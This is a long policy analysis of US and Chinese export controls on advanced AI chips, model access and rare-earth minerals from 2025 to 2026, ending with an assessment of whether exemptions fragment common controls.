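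The strictest category of control starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). For chips with high performance relative to their area, it starts at 1,600. Like MTOPS, the supercomputer measure of the 1990s, TPP does not measure how quickly a chip can retrieve data from memory.

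### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, then relaxed that requirement by tier, much as the computer tiers of 1995 had done. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the countries in each tier:

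| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there |
| 2 | All other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | Licences up to a national quota |
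| 3 | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Licence required, normally refused |

A company could use the Tier 1 exemption only if both it and its ultimate parent were based in Tier 1. An Emirati-owned data centre in France, for example, would not have qualified. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also required the buyer to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier without American permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models.

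Each Tier 2 country had the same quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, so India could buy no more under it than Malta. Outside the quota, a single buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Companies that met strict security standards could also apply for separate, much larger allowances.

American cloud companies had the most to gain from these allowances. A single authorisation would have covered their data centres throughout Tier 2, as long as they kept no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* named Microsoft, Google and Amazon as the likely beneficiaries.

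The case for quotas was that cloud companies build data centres where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, including in some places where Beijing has influence. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the resulting dilemma: American and allied companies had to expand abroad, but each new data centre was another place from which chips could leak.

The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers set during training, and no one can run a model without them. Companies from Tier 1 countries were exempt from this control too if they stored the weights securely.

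### A line through the European Union

Ten EU members were in Tier 1 and seventeen, including Austria, Greece, Poland and Portugal, were in Tier 2. Most dual-use goods move freely within the EU, so a German reseller could have sent a large order of chips to Poland without Germany's permission, but it would have needed US permission.

The split was also inconsistent with the same administration's decision six weeks earlier to exempt 25 EU members from its new rule on chipmaking equipment. Fifteen of those 25 were in Tier 2 for chips, while South Korea and Taiwan, which the equipment exemption had left out, were in Tier 1. This was probably because officials considered whether a government had the authority to stop exports of equipment, but were more concerned about where chips might end up. Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, which had all moved into the top tier for computers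 in 1999, were in the second tier again.

Two European commissioners said they were concerned about the limits on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia and Oracle also criticized the rule, partly because they expected buyers who reached their quotas to turn to Chinese suppliers.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the Bureau of Industry and Security promised a replacement. The bureau argued that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have damaged American diplomacy.

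In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement that based licensing on the size of a planned data centre rather than its location, with the easiest terms for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The draft would also have required investment from foreign companies. The department soon withdrew the proposal, which an official said had never got beyond an early draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

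The bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, noting that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that two parts survived: an exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips, and the Biden administration's worldwide extension of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Because of this extension, Washington can start requiring licences for another country without first claiming jurisdiction over foreign-made chips going there.

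### Quotas for the Gulf

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the same week that his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. All three wanted to build large data centres and still needed licences under the 2023 rules. Washington has since announced terms for each, mostly in press releases, but has not published full agreements. The table therefore combines official announcements with press reports on the UAE.

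| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announced | May 2025 | May 2025 | Economic partnership in May 2025, chip deal on 23 November 2026 |
| Overall quantity | Reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year | No government quota published | Up to 300,000 chips |
| Local operator | G42, reportedly a fifth of the total | Humain | QAI, up to 100,000 chips |
| American operators | Reportedly four-fifths of the total | No share published | Up to 200,000 chips |
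| First large authorisation | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for G42, November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain, November 2025 | None announced separately |
| Duration | Reportedly to at least 2027 | Not published | Through 2028 |
| Security conditions | Security and reporting requirements, details unpublished | The same | Controls on physical and remote access, checks on customers, monitoring by the Bureau of Industry and Security |

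The figures for Qatar come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term American agencies must now use for AI.) Of the three deals, Qatar's is the first for which the U.S. government has published both a total and a split between local and American operators.

Reserving most of the chips for American data centre operators gives Washington more control than a promise from the host government would, because American officials can question and punish those companies at home. The arrangement also guarantees business for American cloud companies, and the department's announcement gives at least as much space to investment and the trade surplus with Qatar as to security.

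A quota counted in chips limits computing power much less tightly than one counted in TPP, because chips differ so much in speed. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, nearly four times that of an H200. QAI's 100,000 chips could total between 1.6 billion TPP, if they were all H200s, and 6 billion, if they were all GB300s. Later chips would raise the total further. The Diffusion Rule's quota for all of Qatar was 790 million TPP, although a Qatari company could have applied for a larger allowance of its own.

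The department did not say which chips qualify, how many Qatar can import each year, or what happens if QAI breaks the security terms. Without an annual limit, Qatar could wait for newer chips and then import most of its quota in 2028.

The UAE moved beyond quotas in July 2026, when the United States placed it in Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close allies and had never before included an Arab state (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). Only the Emirati government and approved companies are exempt from licences for advanced chips. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. Other companies still have to apply.

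The Commerce Department gave mainly strategic and commercial reasons for the UAE's new status. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the department cited the UAE's trade with the United States, its investments there of more than $1 trillion, and its help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February. Washington had granted licence-free trade mainly in return for stricter export controls under section 5(k) in the CoCom period, and again with Canada and AUKUS, but the UAE's status owes more to its value as a partner.

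Other governments in the region now have a precedent to cite. Qatar obtained its quota four months after the UAE's promotion, and the Commerce Department described Qatar's security terms as similar to those in earlier deals in the region. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030, but this is a commercial plan, not a U.S. quota.

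Two other American initiatives have done little to change who needs a licence. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, helps groups of companies sell chips, data centres and models abroad as a package, but the packages must still comply with export controls. Pax Silica, a group on chip supply chains, began with a declaration of shared aims in December 2025, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. Joining does not exempt a country from licensing. Singapore signed the original declaration, and less than a year later the United States introduced a new licence requirement for it and four other countries.

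### The rule of 19 November 2026

After the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, companies in most of South-East Asia could still buy advanced chips without a licence, unless they were Chinese-owned. Chinese companies could also rent chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

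Some chips also reached China physically. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. They note that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers that need no licence. But the servers in this trade that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. The trade figures are good evidence of large-scale diversion, though they cannot confirm the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

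The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) responded to both problems. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never known this to happen before.

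Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Department can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. The requirement applies to Thailand even though it is an American treaty ally.

Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, as long as the supplier files monthly reports.

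Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a data centre in any foreign country if they know that the data centre will give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

The first two provisions give American cloud companies an advantage over allied ones. Here is what they mean for four companies that each want 5,000 H200s for a data centre in Malaysia and have no Chinese customers:

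| Company's headquarters | Licence needed for the chips |
|---|---|
| United States | No, with monthly reports |
| Japan | Yes |
| Malaysia | Yes |
| China | Yes, as before the rule |

American rules on chipmaking equipment treat an American-owned factory in Singapore more strictly than a Dutch-owned one, but the rules on chips favor American companies. A Japanese cloud company was in the exempt tier of the Diffusion Rule at home, but in Malaysia it now needs permission that its American competitors do not need.

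### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The threshold is equivalent to a few hundred recent chips. The TPP figures below follow from the manufacturers' published peak speeds:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so a data centre would exceed the limit by renting three racks to Chinese customers.

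That is very little for training a leading model. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H200s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model. The bureau also wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models on rented chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small contracts.

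The rule also tries to close that loophole directly. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count as one if they share resources and balance work between them as a single system. The licence requirement applies to later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs permission before making them available to Chinese ones. The rule has no de minimis allowance for American chips inside a foreign server. It exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

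This part of the rule does not exempt allies. A German data centre that buys H200s for a Chinese customer needs an American licence once it passes 757 chips, even though Germany was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. Officials will decide applications case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster believes some of the bureau's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements could be challenged.

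The limit does not apply to data centres inside the United States, where no chip has to leave the country. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. A Malaysian operator could reasonably object to having to turn away a customer that an American operator can accept.

The rule also affects chip designers. American regulations presume that an advanced processor from a contract manufacturer is a restricted AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. The bureau has now removed some ways of rebutting this presumption for designers based in countries that need a licence for AI chips. A Singaporean company could therefore have more trouble getting its own design made in Taiwan.

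### Penalties for governments that tolerate evasion

The bureau also warned foreign governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the American export control system, or measures against the companies involved.

The Battle Act of 1951 threatened allies with the loss of American aid, whereas the new warning puts at risk their access to the American market, which is worth much more to an exporter such as Malaysia or Thailand. The warning is also vaguer. Section 5(k) listed the five controls that governments had to introduce, but the new rule does not define "tolerate", so a government that wants to avoid the penalties cannot tell how many inspections or prosecutions would be enough. It also has no promise that better enforcement would remove the licence requirement. In practice it will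 have to ask Washington, which leads back to bilateral negotiation.

The rule had visible effects within three weeks. According to Nanos and colleagues, the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks suspended loans for related projects. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that others looked for American customers and that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips fell.

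These early reactions show that Washington can cut off supply quickly when one American company designs most of the chips. They are weaker evidence of long-run effects, since suppliers often stop shipping while lawyers study a new rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the bureau may still change the threshold or the list of countries.

### Chip sales to China

The Trump administration tightened controls on third countries but relaxed them for some sales to China. The first case was the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rules. Its TPP of 2,368 was well below the main threshold. The administration stopped exports of the chip in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then agreed in July to grant licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

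In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, whose TPP is almost seven times higher. A rule published on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X falls just under the TPP limit, which suggests that officials set the limit to include it.

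The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include:

- shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- production for China may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access; and
- the existing bans on military and other prohibited users still apply.

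The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that this lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. The institute doubts that conditions that are strict on paper will matter much once the chips are in China, where American officials have little power to inspect them. CoCom's members had the same difficulty with computers in the 1970s, and the United States had it again in the 1990s.

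The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington research group, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. That would give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as China's own chipmakers could supply in 2026. The 50 per cent condition sets that upper limit, but actual sales depend on how many licences the US government grants and how many chips Chinese companies are able and willing to buy.

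These sales make it harder for Washington to ask allies for more restraint. The MATCH Act would require the Netherlands to stop selling immersion lithography machines to China, including older models, because Chinese companies might use them to make AI chips. Dutch officials could reply that the United States is selling China better AI chips than those machines can produce. The Malaysian government could add that exporting an H200 to Malaysia now requires an American licence, just as exporting one to China does.

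Washington argues that chips differ from the machines that make them. A Chinese company that buys H200s must return to Nvidia for the next generation, whereas one that buys a lithography machine can produce chips for years and may eventually need no foreign supplier. The distinction is sound and consistent with controlling machines more strictly than chips, but it does not explain why the United States should take a quarter of the value of the chip sales while asking Dutch and Japanese companies to give up revenue altogether.

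So far the H200 sales do not seem to have caused any ally to loosen its controls. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica after the H200 decision, and its public objection to the MATCH Act is about American jurisdiction over Dutch exports. The sales may instead lead allies to ask for something in return when the United States makes further requests. CoCom survived decades of American requests for exceptions, but its other members could veto each request, a power allies do not have over the H200 sales.

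### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the files containing a model's weights, but not use of the model over the internet, and it exempted companies in allied countries. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a much broader control on a single developer, directing Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the terms and consequences. Officials were apparently worried about the models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

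The directive applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States, so a British engineer in California needed the same licence as a company in Shanghai. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

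The Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to the title of a memo by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. This exemption is much narrower than the Diffusion Rule's list of 18 allies. A bank in Germany or a ministry in Japan needed Washington's approval even though its country was a US ally.

The general withdrawal was temporary. By November 2026 Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on public release.

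Woodward and Rogoyski argue that allies should now treat access to leading models as a privilege that Washington can withdraw within days. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, among other precautions. They accept that the danger to national cyber defence is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful attacks. Their warning about dependence is persuasive, but the withdrawal was worldwide partly because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. If it had been able to, allies would still have lost access, but Americans would have kept it.

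A company can withdraw a model far more quickly than a government can recover a shipped chip. When the United States ended most licence-free chip sales to Malaysia and Singapore, buyers there kept the hardware they had already imported, whereas a customer who uses a model over the internet would have nothing left after losing access. An exemption for allied users is therefore worth little unless it includes a promise of notice or continued service, which neither the Diffusion Rule nor the June directive offered.

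The November 2026 rule removed the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights from the American control list, and with it the standing exemption for allies. Washington can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June. Allied governments have no published threshold to help them predict which models it will restrict, and no list of exempt countries they can ask to join.

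## How China and other states without exemptions have responded, 2020–2026

Since 2020 China has built an export control system that resembles the American one in several ways. China has used these controls against the United States, Japan and European companies, and has granted exemptions when a dispute eased. It has also won four votes at the United Nations criticising restrictions on technology trade. Several governments that voted with China were seeking American chips at the same time.

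### The law of 2020 and the controls on minerals

China was a target of Western embargoes during the Cold War and is now an "increasingly assertive user" of export controls, according to China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network. According to SIPRI, Western governments saw China as a proliferator of sensitive technology until the early 2000s. China then tightened its rules, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to the other three regimes. Those applications stalled because members still had doubts about its exports, and China gradually lost interest.

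The Export Control Law of 2020 put China's scattered rules into one framework, which covers dual-use, military and nuclear goods as well as related technology and services. Regulations followed in 2024 and brought China's control lists closer to those of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The new framework also gave Beijing ways to retaliate, including three lists of foreign organisations:

- **The control list.** Exporters may not send dual-use items to the organisations on it.
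- **The watch list.** It names buyers that have not cooperated with Chinese checks on how they use the goods.
- **The Unreliable Entity List.** China can bar a company on this list from trading with it at all.

China named few companies as unreliable before 2025. SIPRI counts four in 2024 and more than 50 in 2025, while Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security* counts three and 76.

China's greatest leverage comes from minerals, because it has a near-monopoly on several that other countries' industries need. Since 2023 it has required export licences for a growing number of them. The multilateral regimes list some of these materials, but only above a certain purity or in a certain form. China also controls materials that other governments do not generally regard as dual-use.

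In December 2024, the month the United States issued wider rules on chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. It also banned all dual-use exports to American military users. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts.

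China has taken similar measures against Japan and Europe. In January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users after remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. On 29 June it added 20 Japanese organisations to its control list, the third round of such measures in six months, according to RSIS's *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026). In April it had listed seven EU organisations over arms sales to Taiwan, one day after the EU announced sanctions that affected Chinese companies. The timing suggests the arms sales were not the only reason.

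### The rule on foreign-made goods

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), claimed authority over trade between other countries. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export three kinds of goods:

1. magnets, parts that contain them, and certain coating materials made outside China, if listed Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1 per cent or more of their value;
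2. listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets; and
3. listed items of Chinese origin that a company sold on from one foreign country to another.

According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, China had never used its export controls this way before. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) describes the first two provisions as Chinese versions of the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. The third works like an American re-export control.

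| | United States | China's October 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic content that brings a foreign product under the law | More than 25% for most destinations, more than 10% for a few, any amount for some sensitive goods | 0.1% or more, counting only listed rare earths |
| Foreign products made with domestic technology | Covered by eleven rules in August 2026 | Covered if the technology concerns rare earths or magnets |
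| Exemptions for named countries | Several, mainly for allies | None |
| Exemption for emergencies | Varies by rule | Humanitarian exports, if the company notifies the ministry within ten working days |

Suppose a German company makes a $1,000 motor whose magnets contain $2 of Chinese dysprosium, one of the listed rare earths. The share is 0.2 per cent, so the company would need a Chinese licence to sell the motor to a robot maker in the Netherlands. If the Dutch company puts it in a $20,000 robot with no other Chinese rare earths, the share falls to 0.01 per cent, which is below the threshold. The rule would therefore have affected makers of parts more than makers of finished machines.

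The ministry would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, for companies on its control and watch lists, and for subsidiaries in which those companies held at least 50 per cent. It would decide case by case on licences for materials used in advanced chips (logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with at least 256 layers), in the equipment that makes them, and in AI research with potential military uses. The rule would have given Beijing a say over supplies to the same companies whose sales to China the United States was restricting. It had no exemption for a Dutch equipment maker, whose location could exempt it from the American rule.

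Svetlicinii and Wen (2026), in *China’s Export Control of Dual Use Items*, criticise China's system for its unclear reach abroad and its flexible national security criteria, which make it hard for companies to plan. The 0.1 per cent threshold was precise, but a company would have had to know the origin and value of tiny amounts of metal in parts it had bought. To address this, the notice required each seller to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese content.

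### Suspended for two months at a time

The rule on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect, because Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, first reached a trade truce in South Korea. Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reported that China suspended the October measures from 7 November 2025 to 10 November 2026. According to Mariani, the pressure over rare earths also led Washington to pause its new Affiliates Rule, which extended American restrictions to companies owned by those on its lists. China obtained this relief by threatening to cut off supplies, whereas American allies have usually obtained relief by tightening their own controls.

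Beijing has since extended the suspensions by only two months each, while the two governments negotiate a longer trade deal. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) give the new dates:

| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 controls, including the rule on foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
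| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| Licences for the rare earths listed in April 2025 | Still required |

The suspension for gallium and the other materials is the closest Chinese equivalent to an exemption for a named country, although it applied to a rival and only returned American buyers to ordinary licensing. The short extensions let China reconsider the suspension every two months. The United States made a similar change when it replaced the open-ended authorisations for South Korean chip plants in China with annual licences.

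### General licences for some buyers

At the end of 2025 China said it had begun to grant general licences for rare earths, which spare exporters from applying for each shipment. The European Commission confirmed that some European companies had benefited, but SIPRI notes reports that China was applying its controls selectively. Like the American authorisations for named companies, these licences can help one manufacturer while its competitor in the same country is still waiting.

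In a 2025 survey, European importers complained of long approval times and unclear procedures. Some also objected to the information the ministry requested, which could include photographs of their production lines. In some cases the licence requirement amounted to a ban. The applications also showed Beijing which foreign companies depended most on Chinese materials, which could help it choose targets in a future dispute.

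American buyers still reported slow licensing in May 2026, although American officials said China was keeping to the truce. Both could be right, because China had promised to suspend certain rules but could still process individual applications slowly.

The controls also burden Chinese companies. Reuters' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs* (2026) reviewed more than 200 enquiries to the commerce ministry and found makers of pill boxes and printed billboards asking whether a small magnet meant they needed a licence. Beijing was still hiring more enforcement staff, and in June 2026 it strengthened its system for reporting violations involving strategic minerals, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.

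Beijing has also been selective about the exemptions it accepts. Washington now permits exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Mariani reports that Beijing restricted imports of it to protect China's own chip industry.

### Four resolutions at the United Nations

In 2021 China made its first UN proposal on arms control in 30 years, according to *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021). The General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) that December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China won further resolutions with the same title in 2022, 2024 and 2026.

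The argument rests on a bargain in the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, under which countries that give up such weapons keep the right to peaceful technology. Developing countries had complained for decades that the supplier regimes infringed that right. In 2022, China left open the possibility of alternatives to the regimes, but SIPRI considers the 2024 text more moderate. That text encouraged governments to continue discussions and explore options "such as formulating guiding principles as appropriate".

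The UN General Assembly's resolution of the same title (2024) still contained two criticisms of the regimes. One paragraph expressed concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries, and about attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements. Another called for those arrangements to be transparent and inclusive. The assembly's committee on disarmament voted separately on the first of these paragraphs and on the one about guiding principles:

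| | Concern about restrictions | Guiding principles | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| For–against–abstaining | 87–53–22 | 94–53–17 | 102–53–25 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | For | For | For |
| Brazil, Singapore, UAE | Abstained | For | For |
| India | Against | Against | Abstained |
| The 33 countries later exempt from the American rule on chipmaking equipment | Against | Against | Against |

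More countries voted in favor than in the assembly's 2021 vote, but the same number voted against. China gained votes from countries that had previously abstained or not voted, but it did not win over the main suppliers as a group.

New Zealand, a supplier state, said in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *United Nations General Assembly* that it supported cooperation on development, but that the resolution would undermine the export control regimes despite changes to the text. The text did not require anyone to leave or change a regime, so the harm New Zealand feared would have to come from a loss of legitimacy. Countries outside the regimes apply the control lists voluntarily, and might stop if they came to see the lists as a way of holding back poorer states.

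China's complaint is stronger against the American chip rules, which single out particular countries, than against the regimes, whose lists do not. But China's own conduct weakens its case. It banned gallium exports to the United States within weeks of the committee's vote in November 2024, and its October 2025 rule would have applied to trade among developing countries as well. Chinese officials see no contradiction because they present their controls as national security measures, and they said those against Japan were meant to curb its "remilitarization". American officials justify their chip controls in the same way, so this defence does not distinguish the two countries' controls.

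The assembly adopted the fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. According to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the resolution urged governments to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. 万 and 曹 (2026), in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, quote a Chinese spokesman as saying that building a "technology iron curtain" had no popular support. After five years the campaign has produced four resolutions but no new body that decides what suppliers may export.

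### Governments between Washington and Beijing

India has moved furthest towards the supplier states. It was once sceptical of the regimes because it thought they blocked transfers of advanced technology, but it later joined three of them. In 2024 it voted with the United States against the two most contentious paragraphs of China's resolution, although it abstained on the resolution as a whole.

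Singapore tried to support both sides. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) explained its vote for the 2021 resolution by calling the text compatible with existing non-proliferation arrangements, and also argued for a robust global system of export controls. In 2024 Singapore abstained on the paragraph criticising restrictions. Malaysia voted for both that paragraph and the whole resolution.

These differences did not affect how Washington treated the two countries' access to chips. The five countries that became subject to the American chip licence requirement in November 2026, including Singapore and Malaysia, had all voted for the 2024 resolution, but so had Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which obtained large chip deals. Washington evidently gave more weight to the risk of diversion and a country's value as a partner than to its vote at the UN.

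Some allies with exemptions also consult China on export controls. In November 2026, while the Netherlands was trying to stop the MATCH Act, its foreign minister visited China. The two governments reaffirmed the importance of these consultations in a declaration (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs*). It did not commit the Netherlands to license any particular machine.

### How many chips China could export

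In 2026, China made too few AI chips to be a large-scale alternative for governments that could not get enough American ones. The Institute for Progress's estimate of what Chinese chipmakers could supply that year is equivalent to roughly 250,000 H200s. The UAE alone reportedly has a quota of up to twice that many American chips a year, many of which may be much faster than an H200.

China could not have filled that quota even by exporting every AI chip it made. Its restrictions on H200 imports also push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, which leaves fewer for foreign buyers. But a small country needs far fewer chips than the UAE, so China could still supply a few favoured customers, and more if its production grows.

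## Whether the past cases predict fragmentation

The argument that exemptions break up common controls has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An exemption shows other governments that the rule gives way to politics.
2. Other suppliers then claim exemptions of their own.
3. They have comparable goods to sell.
4. Nobody can stop them.
5. Common control therefore breaks down.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. A supplier that resents someone else's exemption does little damage if it has nothing to sell, or if selling would cut it off from a part it cannot replace. In most past cases other suppliers had the goods, but they usually had reasons to sell that did not depend on anyone's exemption. For AI chips, by contrast, allies have growing grievances about American exemptions but almost no comparable chips of their own to sell.

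### What governments learn from an exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the best evidence for the idea that governments learn from exemptions to ignore a rule. Russia stopped fuelling the Tarapur reactors while Washington defended the full-scope safeguards condition, and resumed once Washington wanted an exemption for India.

Other exemptions did not lead to fragmentation. CoCom's easier terms for China did not spread to other buyers as long as the reason for them applied only to China. According to Hibbs, the United States and other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime interpreted its guidelines generously so that Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea could join without giving up offensive missiles. Even so, the regime's members still share a control list.

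An exemption seems to do the most damage when other suppliers can use the same reason to justify their own. By that test, the AUKUS exemption is fairly safe, because a government that cites it as a precedent must first tighten its own controls. The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China is riskier because the United States justifies it partly by the revenue, an argument every supplier can make.

### Whether other suppliers follow

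The clearest example of one supplier copying another involves illegal sales. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, recount that Toshiba had refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones in breach of CoCom's rules. Paris later explained that the French machines were only slightly above the limits and had been sold during the détente years. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, adds that Kongsberg had worked since the early 1970s with toolmakers in France, Germany, Italy and Britain to sell the Soviet Union potentially dangerous equipment. Companies did this without needing an exemption, copying rivals that were breaking the rules and going unpunished.

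Lind and Mastanduno also argue that other CoCom members requested more exceptions as Washington requested more. The figures from the 1970s fit this only partly. The number of requests fell sharply in 1976, when it should have kept rising if exceptions simply led to more exceptions. The American share of requests stayed fairly steady, which could mean that other members were copying Washington, but could equally mean that all the members were responding to détente.

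Türkiye's drone exports and China's reactor sales to Pakistan followed exemptions that critics had warned about, but both suppliers had begun preparing earlier. The exemptions gave them an answer to American objections but were not their reason for selling.

### Who else could supply the goods

Advanced computing differs most from the past cases in having fewer suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. China does not yet make enough AI chips to replace American ones abroad, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* estimates that Chinese-made lithography machines meet about 1 per cent of the country's needs.

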